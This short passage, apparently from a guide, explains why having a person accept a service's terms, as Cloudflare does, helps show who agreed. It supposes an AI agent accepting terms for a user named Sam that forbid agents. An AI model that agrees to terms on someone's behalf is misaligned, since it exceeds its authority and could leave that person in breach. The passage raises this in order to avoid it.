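Asking a person to accept the terms, as Cloudflare does, makes it much easier to show who agreed. This is worth doing even if the user doesn't read every line, because some terms forbid AI agents, and an agent that accepts them for Sam could put him in breach as soon as it continues using the service.
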